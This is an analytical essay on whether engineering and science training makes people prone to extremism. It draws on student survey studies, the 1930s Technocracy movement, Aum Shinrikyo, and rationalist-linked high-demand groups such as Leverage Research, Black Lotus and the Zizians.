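The two statements behind the 12-point difference had a conservative slant, so the answers partly measure whether people lean left or right, not only how extreme they are. One statement was about patriotic Americans taking the law into their own hands, and the other was about using force to save the traditional American way of life. A left-wing graduate could reject both and still approve of breaking the law for another cause.

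These surveys also questioned each person only once, often long after graduation. People who already disliked the use of force may have been more likely to choose history than accounting. A field's average income no longer predicted its graduates' opinions once the analysis accounted for how human-centered the field was. This agrees with Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's finding about expected pay, but it doesn't show that the courses caused the difference in opinions.

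The panel data only partly fit the theory. The theory can explain why the social sciences and humanities moved students left and business moved them right. But education counts as a strongly human-centered field, and health and education students, taken together, finished slightly to the right of natural science students. Physics and chemistry students learn little in their courses about why people are poor, yet they moved left more than future teachers and nurses did.

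Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also measured students' concern for other people more directly by asking how important they found helping others in difficulty. Studying engineering lowered students' ratings by 0.14 standard deviations compared with studying natural science, more than any other field did. But natural science students came to value helping others more during college, by about 0.11 standard deviations, so the figures imply that engineering students hardly changed.

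### A study in which science made students more liberal

An earlier set of studies seems to contradict the ranking of fields. Ma-Kellams, Rocci Ruiz and colleagues (2014), in *Not All Education is Equally Liberal*, argued that science makes students more liberal than other subjects do. They reasoned that scientific work rewards impartiality and fairness, and that people who absorb those values are less willing to accept inequality between groups.

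In the first of three studies, 196 students at a university in New England rated their agreement with 18 political statements on a seven-point scale. Among first- and second-year students, the average score for liberal views was almost the same in the sciences, the social sciences and other subjects. Among third- and fourth-year students, it was 4.15 in the sciences, 3.73 in the social sciences and 3.76 in other subjects. A second study, of 100 students, found a similar pattern, with later-year science students more liberal than early-year ones. In the third study, of 58 students and graduates, those from the sciences also called themselves more liberal.

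Ma-Kellams and colleagues concluded that selection could not explain the difference, since it appeared only in the later years. But they compared different students in each year instead of following the same students over time. The third-year students may have arrived more liberal than the first-year students did, and conservatives may have switched out of science. The samples were also so small that the result depends on a few dozen students.

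The way Ma-Kellams and colleagues grouped subjects could also account for much of the difference they found. They counted psychology, which leans left, as a science, and it made up a third of the science group in the second study. They counted economics, which leans right, as a social science. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer put psychology with the social sciences and economics with business, because economics has much the same effect on students as business does.

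The remaining results are compatible with the larger study, in which natural science students became more liberal during college, though their views shifted less than those of humanities and social science students. We can learn little about engineering from Ma-Kellams and colleagues' results, because only 10 percent of the science students in their first study were engineers.

The second study also asked students how they react to ambiguity, contradiction and change, which bears on the need for cognitive closure. Their answers were related to their politics, but science students did not differ from the others. This is evidence against the idea that scientists in general dislike ambiguity more than other students do. It leaves open whether engineers do, since most of the science students were in biology or psychology.

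### From opinions to extremism

The strongest evidence therefore supports a small training effect on ordinary political opinions. To estimate how much an effect of this size could contribute to extremism, suppose that the risk of becoming a violent extremist rises as a person moves right on Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's scale. This assumption is generous, because the scale measures ordinary conservatism. If each standard deviation doubled the risk, engineering's shift of 0.06 standard deviations would make an engineer about 4 percent more likely than a natural scientist to become an extremist. If instead only people beyond an extreme cutoff on the scale became extremists, as in the earlier personality example, the increase would be about 27 percent.

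The shift relative to the humanities and social sciences is about 0.15, and the same two calculations give increases of about 11 and 80 percent. An odds ratio of 3.5, like the one for engineers among violent Islamists, is an increase of roughly 250 percent. Even under the most favorable assumption, a training effect of this size would leave most of the excess of engineers unexplained.

Students also tended to move away from the ends of the scale. Of the engineering students who called themselves far right on arrival, 79 percent chose a more moderate label at graduation. Only 3 percent of those who arrived as conservatives had moved to the far right. The figures for humanities students were almost the same. Some of this movement is noise, since few people pick an extreme answer twice, but there is no sign that engineering degrees radicalize conservatives.

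The results for activism are similar. Compared with natural science, engineering slightly reduced how often students took part in demonstrations and discussed politics, while the humanities and social sciences increased both. Engineering students also became more likely to believe that an individual can do little to change society. Ketchley and Biggs suggested that students in Egypt protest when they feel able to influence politics. If they are right, American engineering courses should make protest a little less likely. A sense of powerlessness might push a few people toward illegal action instead, but these surveys did not cover that.

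None of this rules out a strong effect on a few students. An average over 300,000 people would hardly change if a course radicalized one in 10,000 of them. Radicalized students may also be missing from the data. Only about 29 percent of the students who answered the first questionnaire in the relevant years also answered the second, and any who had dropped out to devote themselves to a cause would not have been there to answer it. Many of the Egyptian students arrested after the coup were in their first or second year, and some may never have graduated.

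The results may not apply elsewhere, either. An American engineering student in the 1990s had good job prospects and could vote for an opposition party. An engineering student in Cairo in the 1970s attended similar lectures on mechanics but had worse job prospects and lived under a government that left little room for peaceful opposition. If a course affects people differently depending on what happens to them afterward, surveys of American students won't show the difference.

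Teaching about extremism can affect support for it. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer cite a 2024 study by Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer of history teaching in Germany, where some curricula emphasized Nazi repression more and others emphasized communist repression more. The emphasis affected how susceptible people were to right-wing or left-wing extremism. Engineering courses seldom contain anything comparable, so if they make some students more open to extremism, they would have to do so through general habits of thought, which neither questionnaire measured.

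## Technocracy and Aum Shinrikyo

In both the American Technocracy movement and Aum Shinrikyo, the language of the doctrine was not a good guide to who would accept it. The Technocracy movement of the 1930s promised to run society like a machine, so engineers should have been eager to join if technical training leaves people with habits of thought that student surveys miss. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, offered enlightenment, yet several of its leaders were trained scientists.

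### Veblen's engineers

The economist Thorstein Veblen proposed rule by engineers in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that business owners left machines and workers idle because they cared about profit rather than output. He wanted a small council of technical experts to replace them and decide how much power, equipment and material each industry received. Hayek later argued that no such council could know enough to make these decisions.

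Like Hayek, Veblen believed that training shapes judgment, but he worried about commercial training. He would have kept anyone trained for business out of every responsible post, because habit had left them "irretrievably biased" toward profit. He also thought that few engineers understood economics, so the council would need economists to advise it.

Veblen did not expect engineers to support the plan soon. He wrote that they served the owners with "something more than a hired-man's loyalty", and that the public thought of them as over-specialized cranks. *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (Stabile, 1987) finds that Veblen had placed his hopes in industrial workers before he turned to engineers, and that he was reacting each time to the group's political activity. One group of engineers and reformers, the New Machine, had announced in 1916 that it intended to gain political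 and economic power. According to *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970), it survived only briefly.

### Howard Scott's plan

Around 1920 Howard Scott, who called himself an engineer, formed a group in New York called the Technical Alliance. Its prospectus named 17 people, including Veblen, but listed only three besides Scott as engineers. The others included two architects, two physicians, a physicist, a forester and an accountant. One of Veblen's colleagues wrote that nobody had asked most of them before using their names.

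Scott's own training was doubtful. *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston, 2017) describes him as self-taught. Guido Marx, who had come from California to lecture on the engineer's role in society, met Scott and found that he used technical terms so inaccurately that Marx could not believe he was a trained technician. According to Time's *Science* column in December 1932, other members of the Alliance wrongly believed he had a doctorate from a German technical university.

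Scott liked to explain his ideas with a story about streetcars. Cities had put up signs and passed laws to stop passengers from riding on the open platforms, but passengers rode there anyway. Then engineers built cars without platforms. Scott concluded that social problems were really technical ones, which engineers could solve but politics and education could not. Johnston traces the story to a 1921 newspaper interview and finds Scott still telling it in the late 1950s.

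He wanted to redesign the economy in the same way. Planners would measure the cost of goods by the energy needed to make them, and every citizen would receive an equal income in energy certificates. The planners would use records of what people bought to decide how much to produce next. Technical experts would run each industry, and political parties and elected government would disappear.

*Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, published in American Heritage, objects that pricing goods by the energy used to make them would only replace one price system with another. The new system would probably also be worse. Two goods can take the same energy to make even if one uses up a scarce metal or needs a rare skill, and their equal prices would give buyers no reason to save the scarcer one.

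### Sudden fame and slower decline

The Alliance broke up in 1921 after Scott refused to show the other members its accounts. By 1932, during the Depression, he was directing a survey of energy use in American industry from rooms at Columbia University, helped by unemployed draftsmen. People who had lost faith in economists heard that his charts had predicted the crash. By December Technocracy was a national craze, and one West Coast publisher reported selling 50,000 copies of a pamphlet in just over two weeks.

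The craze ended almost as quickly as it had begun. On January 13, 1933, Scott spoke to bankers, industrialists and artists at a New York hotel, and to a national radio audience. He struggled for words and said that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power". Later that month, four of the survey's most important members resigned, saying they disagreed with some of his statements.

Scott's followers then split. The Continental Committee on Technocracy wanted reform through elected government. Scott's own organization, Technocracy Inc., expected the economy to collapse and hoped to have people trained and ready to run it when that happened. The Continental Committee soon dissolved into other reform groups, while Technocracy Inc. lasted for decades. Adair estimates that its membership peaked between 1938 and 1940, long after most newspapers had lost interest.

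Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes the movement's rapid decline to its failure to reconcile rule by experts with democracy. That may well explain why the movement never came near power, but it explains the membership less well, because Technocracy Inc. was openly authoritarian while it was growing.

### Who joined, and what engineers thought

Nobody knows how many Technocrats were engineers, because Technocracy Inc. kept its membership figures secret even from its members. American Heritage suggests that the clubs of early 1933 may have had as many as 250,000 members. The Continental Committee claimed the same number that May, a claim Adair considers clearly inflated.

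Historians give different accounts of the engineers' part in the movement. Johnston writes of a "strong coterie of engineers" alongside wider audiences, and an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes engineers and scientists as a "significant fraction" of the members and audiences, including some who had worked on the atomic bomb. But Adair found that Technocracy Inc. could not recruit or keep the technicians it wanted, and had to change its goals over the years as this became clear.

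These accounts can both be true because engineers were rare. In December 1932 Time put the number of American engineers and technical experts at 300,000, or about 0.4 percent of adults. If 2 percent of Technocrats were engineers, that would have been about five times their share of the adult population, or about two and a half times the expected share if nearly all the members were men. Scott would still have had far too few engineers to run a continent.

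According to a news agency report that Time's *Science* column repeated in January 1933, the movement had secretly enlisted about 2,000 engineers, scientists and laboratory workers. This is the only figure for technical recruits. Even if it was accurate and all of the recruits were engineers, more than 99 percent of the country's engineers had not joined.

Engineering's professional bodies were hostile to Technocracy. The American Engineering Council, which represented engineering societies, called it the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", and a 1933 Science News article was titled *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy*. But these bodies had a reputation to protect, and ordinary engineers may have been more sympathetic than their leaders.

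Seven engineering professors gave their opinions in the Ohio State Engineer's *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933). The dean rejected the movement and complained of its exaggerations. The chemical engineer James Withrow saw much good in it, but thought greed would take over whether the rulers called themselves engineers or politicians. Two others came close to accepting its central idea. The electrical engineer E. E. Dreese wanted government to apply engineering methods to keep an industrial society working. The mechanical engineer C. A. Norman wrote that engineers could supply everyone with comforts if the economic system did not prevent them, and that it was no wonder they "chafe under this restraint".

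Norman's complaint closely resembles the resentment Hayek attributed to engineers. Yet Norman also regretted that the public might identify the idea with some of the movement's personalities, and none of the seven said he had joined. Seven professors at one university can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that an engineer could share the outlook without wanting to associate with Howard Scott.

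Adair spent about a year with the Vancouver group, one of the last still active, and concluded that some attitudes researchers treat as reasons for joining a movement may instead develop after people join. A committed Technocrat's faith in measurement might therefore have come from the study classes, whatever his occupation, so giving members a personality test would not have helped much to explain why they joined.

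### Aum Shinrikyo's doctrine

Aum Shinrikyo's teachings were religious and had little to do with engineering. The group's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partially blind yoga teacher who claimed to have reached final enlightenment in the Himalayas in 1986. He combined Tibetan Buddhist practices with Hindu ideas and Christian prophecies of Armageddon, and taught that almost everyone outside the group was hopelessly defiled by bad karma, the burden of wrongs done in this life and earlier ones.

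According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara began to speak of the end of the world in 1987, when he still said that Aum could prevent it by leading enough people to enlightenment. He was still optimistic in August 1988, when the group opened a commune in the countryside. By about September, he had grown frustrated with disciples who made little progress and had begun to beat some of them. He also developed the doctrine of *poa*, adapted from a Tibetan practice for the moment of death. In his version, killing a person could be an act of compassion because it led to a better rebirth.

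In 1989, Aum members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and baby. They released sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The philosopher Morioka puts the toll in Tokyo at 13 dead and roughly 6,000 injured. He was shocked that the leaders who made the gas were scientists of his own generation, who sincerely believed they were saving souls.

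### What former members said drew them

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had earlier studied Nazi doctors and Chinese "thought reform", began research on Aum in 1995 and interviewed former members. Drawing on their accounts, he told Shainberg in an interview for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* that many people first came to Asahara for yoga lessons, and that professionals and young university graduates were common among them. He said they wanted something spiritual, and some had found ordinary Japanese Buddhism lifeless.

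They remembered a feeling of great energy best. Long meditation, breathing exercises that reduced their oxygen and, later, drugs such as LSD gave many of them visions of bright light. One man, who was attending Asahara's trial every day and learning about crimes he had known nothing of, told Lifton that he had never lost his sense of how much energy he had in Aum, though it was now fading.

These experiences made Asahara's other claims more believable, because he had promised that the exercises would produce unusual states and they did. Lifton thinks that a teacher who can bring about such states gains great influence over a student, whether the teacher is a Zen master or a criminal. A person with scientific training might be especially impressed by a result he had tested on himself. But the test showed only that the exercises worked, not that Asahara was right about karma and Armageddon.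 There is also no sign that scientists were more likely than other members to make this mistake.

Asahara also attacked Japanese schools and companies as authoritarian, which made sense to young people who felt they could not keep up with the demands on them, or did not want to. *The Aum Shinrikyo Report* similarly describes recruits looking for relief from a society organized around careers and success.

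All of these people gave their accounts after the group had collapsed and the public had turned against them, so they had reasons to present themselves as seekers deceived by a guru. But their accounts agree on the energy and the visions, and their nostalgia is hard to explain as an excuse because it didn't improve their reputations.

### How commitment deepened

Lifton gave Shainberg the usual estimate that Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. Fewer than 3,000 were full-time devotees, who left their families and lived in isolated communities. Most ordinary members did not know about the weapons or the plans for violence. The doctrine had therefore attracted thousands of people who never agreed to kill anyone, so an explanation of the attacks has to cover what happened to a much smaller group.

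Lifton's explanation draws on his work on totalism, his term for a group's attempt to control its members' surroundings and inner lives. The groups he had studied earlier controlled what members heard, demanded purity and confession, and treated their doctrine as both sacred and scientific truth. He came to think that the key to controlling people was to control their guilt and shame.

Asahara's teaching about karma made members feel guilty for previous lives that they could not remember and only he could judge. Many forms of Buddhism teach that people can improve their karma by behaving well, but Asahara taught that Aum members could do so only by following him. He thereby claimed authority over their past lives and future rebirths as well as their present lives.

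The disciples wanted to merge with Asahara. Lifton's book, in a passage quoted by Apologetics Index, reports that he spoke of a disciple becoming a "clone" of the guru. One young man described a vision in which he rose toward Asahara, who sat at the top of a pyramid of human beings, until they became the same person. Members gave up their own judgment, but they shared in Asahara's importance because they expected to lead the world after Armageddon.

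CESNUR, a research center on new religions, reviewed Lifton's book in *Killing Fields*. According to the review, the first of Lifton's seven characteristics of "world-destroying cults" is "totalized guruism", in which followers accept no deity beyond the guru, and both he and they stop seeing the difference between metaphor and reality. Aum came to plan for the end of the world, which believers in many religions can treat as a symbol.

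Members then had a lot to lose by doubting. A member who left would lose his home and friends, and he had learned to expect terrible consequences in future lives for leaving. Some former members told Lifton that they felt guilty and afraid because they had "broken the pipeline" to the guru. Others called Asahara a criminal and then wondered aloud whether he had been their teacher in an earlier life.

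The crimes also made it harder for the leaders to turn back. As reporters and parents' groups exposed Aum's conduct, Asahara saw enemies everywhere and began looking for spies within the group. The subway attack was a hurried response to news of a coming police raid.

Accounts differ on whether this pressure changed Asahara. The usual account is that Aum began as an ordinary new religion and turned violent when society resisted it. Lifton thinks Asahara was paranoid and megalomaniacal from the start, and broke down when he began to lose control of the small world around him. The beatings of 1988 support Lifton's view, since they came before the worst of the outside pressure. On either account, members whose lives and hopes depended on one man had little chance of stopping him.

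### Were scientists over-represented?

There seems to be no published count of Aum members with technical degrees. EBSCO describes "many" of Asahara's followers as highly educated or trained in science and medicine, but gives no figures. A few famous cases could easily mislead, because random recruitment could also have produced them. Suppose that 3 percent of the people Aum tried to attract had degrees in science, engineering or medicine. If it had recruited 10,000 of those people at random, about 300 would have had such degrees, enough to staff its laboratories many times over.

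The evidence about leaders is a little better. Seiichi Endo trained as a veterinarian and studied viruses and genetic engineering at Kyoto University. Fumihiro Joyu, the group's spokesman, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Kiyohide Hayakawa, its minister of construction, studied agriculture. Technical graduates were probably over-represented among the leaders, but the best-known members are known from chemical weapons trials, which would have involved chemists and biologists whatever the rest of the group had studied.

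Asahara's need for skills could explain much of this. According to publisher Macmillan's summary of *Destroying the World to Save It*, Lifton's book on his research, Asahara recruited scientists as disciples and then had them produce weapons. This fits the recruitment explanation better than anything known about the jihadist groups, where engineers mostly did other work.

But the summary does not show whether Asahara sought out scientists or made use of those who came. Many of his early followers came for yoga, years before the group began making weapons. He may have promoted the followers whose training he could use, which would put technical people at the top even if they were no more common among members than in the general population. Technocracy Inc., by contrast, tried to recruit technicians and failed, although its doctrine offered them control of a continent. So a movement's need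 for skilled people does not guarantee that they will join, and Aum's scientists must have had their own reasons for joining.

One possible reason scientists joined Aum is disappointment with conventional careers. Middle Eastern engineers found their careers blocked, but Aum grew during Japan's economic boom, when graduates of leading universities had excellent prospects. Its recruits seem to have disliked the lives open to them. That could explain why successful young people joined, but not why so many of them were scientists, since lawyers and economists faced the same companies and long hours.

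Some writers think the training itself was responsible. In *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, Ueshima calls it almost inevitable that so many followers had science degrees from elite universities. He argues that people who reason well are more likely to notice the limits of reason, much as doctors learn the limits of medicine by watching people suffer. When these graduates saw that knowledge would not make life easier, he says, they looked for a simpler path. He adds that in the 1960s such people might have gone into politics.

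Ueshima's argument is hard to test. It assumes an excess of science graduates that nobody has measured. It is also almost the opposite of the theory in *Engineers of Jihad*, which stresses a liking for clear answers. If scientists might join because they believe in reason too much or because they have stopped believing in it, almost any scientist who joins will seem to confirm one theory or the other. Ueshima's remark about the 1960s fits the academic-elite explanation from Egypt at least as well as it fits his own.

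Aum's medical side also does not fit a theory about engineers. Lifton found that Aum, like the Nazi Party, was strangely attractive to doctors. Aum claimed to heal people by killing them, so medicine had an obvious place in the movement.

A fairer test would compare new members of Aum with new members of other Japanese religions, by subject studied and year of joining. Shimazono's *In the Wake of Aum* argues that researchers should see the group as a product of Japanese religious culture, which includes movements too large to dismiss as fringe groups. Asahara had belonged to one, Agon-shu, and took some of his ideas about gurus from it. If Agon-shu attracted just as many science graduates, their presence in Aum would reveal something about religion among young Japanese graduates but very little about terrorism.

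### Expecting the end without causing it

Technocracy Inc. had some of the features that made Aum dangerous. Its members expected the economic system to collapse, and the predicted date kept moving. In late 1932 a sympathetic Vancouver newspaper warned of national bankruptcy within 18 months. Scott later said the collapse would come by 1940, and in 1935 he moved the date up to 1937. That year the Vancouver members' magazine said that the leaders had plans they could not yet reveal, and that every true Technocrat would "obey without question" when the time came.

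Yet the Technocrats never started their revolution. Adair argues that people have less reason to bring about a great change if they believe it will come soon anyway. Scott's followers thought the collapse would happen without their help, so they studied and recruited while they waited.

Aum shows that this is not a general rule. Its members also thought the end was coming, and some of them tried to cause it. Lifton sees that attempt as the main difference between Aum and the many other groups that expect the end. Asahara gave his disciples a reason to act by teaching that killing could save its victims. Scott's theory had no equivalent, though *Time* reported in 1933 that he had spoken of using bayonets on people who refused to join. He denied advocating force.

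Aum also demanded much more of its members' lives than Technocracy did. A new Technocrat attended a study class one night a week for four or five months and went home afterward to people who could argue with him. In California, members moved back and forth between Scott's organization and its rival. Aum's devotees lived together in places where Asahara could have them beaten, and many of its members have never been found.

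Communal life may therefore have mattered more than anything the members had studied, but two cases can't establish that, especially since the movements also differed in country, religion, decade and, perhaps most important, the mental state of their leaders. Even a strict commune that expects the end of the world is very unlikely to attack a city. Thousands of new religions have appeared in Japan since the nineteenth century, some with gurus and prophecies much like Asahara's, and someone who had studied only Aum would greatly overestimate the danger of the others.

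## Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better and act on their conclusions. It grew around the online forum LessWrong and *The Sequences*, a long series of blog posts on clear thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many members live in the San Francisco Bay Area, often in shared houses. Most lead fairly ordinary lives, but a few joined small groups that took up nearly all their time and, like Aum Shinrikyo, held beliefs that outsiders found bizarre.

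The community also helped found the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky feared that a machine much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, and he hoped that better reasoning would help others see the danger. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the problem years before most of today's leading AI companies existed. A sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), taught the community's methods in workshops. Rationalists also have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and has paid for much AI safety work.

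The fullest account of the small groups is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), in the magazine *Asterisk*. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, and others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. They probably told Brennan things they would not have told a stranger, but Brennan is too close to the subject to be a neutral judge of it.

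Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, and mostly avoids arguing about which ones were cults. A more neutral term than "cult" is "high-demand group", meaning one that asks for most of a member's time, loyalty and social life. Such a group can be good for its members.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research began in 2011 as a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. Its many small teams worked on projects ranging from articles about the broad course of human history to a new cryptocurrency. Much of its effort went into Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how all of a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together.

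The theory came with two techniques. In "charting", a researcher drew a diagram of how someone's mental processes were connected, so that the person could understand a problem and resolve it. In "belief reporting", the person firmly decided to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, treat this as a discovery and end the relationship.

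The researchers noticed that Connection Theory didn't explain everything and looked for alternatives, as good researchers should. But their new ideas were even harder to test. While exploring bodywork and other alternative practices, they came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously noticed. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Many later became convinced that the occult could really manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries could involve somebody's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually broke into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

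Lifton saw a similar confusion of metaphor and reality in Aum and connected it with total devotion to a guru. Leverage had no guru, and Brennan's interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame. They said that in the worst teams everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session and then lie awake with panic attacks from sessions she had been through herself.

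The researchers lived together and mostly socialized and dated within the organization, which also arranged their meals, transport and mail. When debugging sessions set off mental health crises, Leverage looked after the people affected. This was kind, but together these arrangements meant that a researcher who left would lose a job, a home, a therapist and most of their friends. Some who left felt helpless in the outside world. The teams also kept their research secret from each other, so the healthier teams could not see what was going wrong in the others.

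Not everyone had a bad experience. Olli Payne attended a June 2018 workshop run by Paradigm Academy, Leverage's sister organization, which trained individuals and helped start companies. He found its tools "incredibly useful" and worked there from August 2019 to April 2020. His account doesn't contradict the others, because he worked on the training side for less than a year, and people who disliked the workshops were unlikely to apply for a job there. It also fits Brennan's finding that conditions differed greatly between teams.

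### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Members shared several systems of ideas, including one based on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*, that were supposed to help them ignore social conventions and take control of their lives. Dill supposedly understood these systems best, which gave him great influence over the others.

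Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others about it. He said men make choices mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. He attributed outsiders' actions to selfish motives, and when an outsider was popular, he pointed out or invented ways that person exploited others. The doctrine was hard to refute from inside the group because members could take a generous act as a sign that the selfish motive was well hidden. It also gave them a reason to distrust anyone who might have warned them about Dill. One interviewee considered this ideology more harmful than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, and needed a long time to trust people again.

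When a member objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several other followers to talk to the member. When three of them told Dill he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. This works even for an unpopular leader. If each of four followers has only a one in three chance of taking his side, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is about 80 percent. The member then hears from an apparently independent friend that the leader was right.

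Dill also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They were consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, so they concluded that his recovery was worth almost any amount of their time, money or emotional energy.

Yet some members remember parts of Black Lotus fondly. One had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen people, and he was good at it. Another thought the group would have been fine without Dill. This is almost the reverse of Leverage, where no leader's departure would have solved the problem.

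### The Zizians and their decision theory

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists connected with Ziz LaSota, who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The name comes from outsiders. LaSota rejects it and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to a June 2026 Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

In 2017 LaSota began gathering people to live on boats, partly to escape high rents. They acquired an old tugboat but struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. She also turned against CFAR and MIRI, which she and her associates accused of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 police arrested her and several others at a protest against a CFAR event. Some of the group later moved into trailers and box trucks on land owned by Curtis Lind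 in Vallejo, California.

The Zizians believe that eating meat is gravely wrong. They also believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. Brennan suspects that trying to sleep this way impaired their reasoning.

The belief most relevant to the violence concerns decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In a common approach, people compare the consequences of the acts available to them now. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which people choose as if they were deciding both what everyone who reasons the same way will do and what anyone who can predict their reasoning will expect. The difference matters for blackmail. Once a threat has been made, giving in may have the best consequences, but a person whom others expect to give in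 will attract more threats.

Suppose that a person loses 10 units by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by fighting it, and that someone known for giving in receives ten threats a year. A person who always gives in then loses 100 units a year. A person who always fights loses less only if a reputation for fighting cuts the threats to fewer than one every ten years.

The argument therefore works only if the people making threats know about the policy and change their behavior because of it. A landlord owed rent will probably sue whatever his tenants think about decision theory, and a border agent who stops a car doesn't know what the driver thinks. In those cases fighting is just as harmful to the person who fights, and it deters nobody. By Brennan's account, the Zizians nevertheless took the theory to mean that one should always escalate when threatened.

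### Six deaths and the criminal cases

Six people have died in incidents that investigators link to the group. In November 2022, when several members faced eviction from Lind's property, attackers stabbed him with a sword. He shot and killed Emma Borhanian, a member of the group. On New Year's Eve that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, the border agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont, and he and a passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the gunfight that followed.

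| Death | Who faces a murder charge | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, on the theory that their attack on Lind led him to shoot her | Trial due in January 2027 after repeated delays; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in early 2026 |
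| David Maland | Teresa Youngblut, who could face the death penalty | Pleaded not guilty; lawyers still exchanging evidence in September 2026 |

All seven defendants were still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY. They include LaSota and Daniel Blank, whom Maryland police arrested with Zajko in February 2025 on trespassing, gun and drug charges. Whittle (2026) reported that Blank left jail on bail that February.

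Journalists have sometimes claimed more than the courts have found. Courthouse News wrote of the killings LaSota's "followers have carried out", but noted that prosecutors had not charged her with any of them. The June 2026 report mentions gun, drug and trespassing charges against her, an earlier charge of obstructing the investigation in Pennsylvania, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge ordered an evaluation of her mental competence in the federal case. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on November 12 that she will represent herself in that case.

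The evidence in the murder cases is also in dispute. The Pennsylvania prosecutor says he is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, but admits he has no "smoking gun" and doesn't know who her accomplices were (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. Youngblut's lawyer argued in July that there are reasons to question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of what officers said about the Vermont shooting (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). The California case against Dao and Leatham lost its main witness when Lind died.

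Brennan has no doubt that the group's decision theory caused the violence, but calls any claim about what went on inside the group speculative because there are no former members to interview. The evidence is that members argued for the theory for years before anyone was hurt, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, nobody in the group was in a position to coerce him.

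But the attacks on Lind also have ordinary explanations. He was evicting his tenants in 2022, and in 2025 he was about to testify against two of them. People with no interest in philosophy have attacked landlords and witnesses for the same reasons. Even the prosecutor says it is hard to speculate about the motive in the Zajkos' deaths. The theory may have made violence seem justified to people who already had a reason for it. It can't be a sufficient cause, since many rationalists are interested in decision theory and very few of them have attacked anyone.

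News reports usually mention AI among the group's concerns, and The Independent describes its members as "haunted by visions of an AI apocalypse". None of the four people members are accused of murdering in the Zajko, Lind and Maland cases had any reported connection to AI. The group's known conflict with AI safety organizations consisted of accusations and a protest. These deaths are therefore poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack those who build it.

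### What the members had studied

The Associated Press has repeatedly called the Zizians "young, highly intelligent computer scientists", a description of the group that doesn't establish how many of them had computer science degrees. LaSota's degree is well documented, though accounts differ on the subject. WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* reports that she graduated in computer science from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, while others call it computer engineering. She interned at NASA and began a master's degree in Illinois but did not finish it. Snyder was a data scientist, a job people enter from many subjects.

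Even if every Zizian had studied computing, that would show little about computing students in general. The group recruited among rationalists, a community that formed around an AI researcher's essays and where programming is a common career. The Zizians should therefore be compared with other rationalists, and it would not be surprising if a dozen rationalists picked at random were all programmers. Brennan does not report what members of Leverage or Black Lotus had studied, and none of the explanations that follow depends on a technical degree.

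### Acting on unusual ideas

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, though isolation had made things worse. Many academics instead treat a high-demand group's beliefs as excuses for control that really comes from threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader.

Two rationalist ideals give beliefs more influence over what people do. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it. The other is "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if that requires doing something unusual or breaking rules. Most people who hear a clever argument for an alarming conclusion ignore it. That can be a mistake, but it protects them from errors in the argument that they can't find. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten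 are right is about 35 percent. Someone who finds every step convincing may still feel almost sure of the conclusion.

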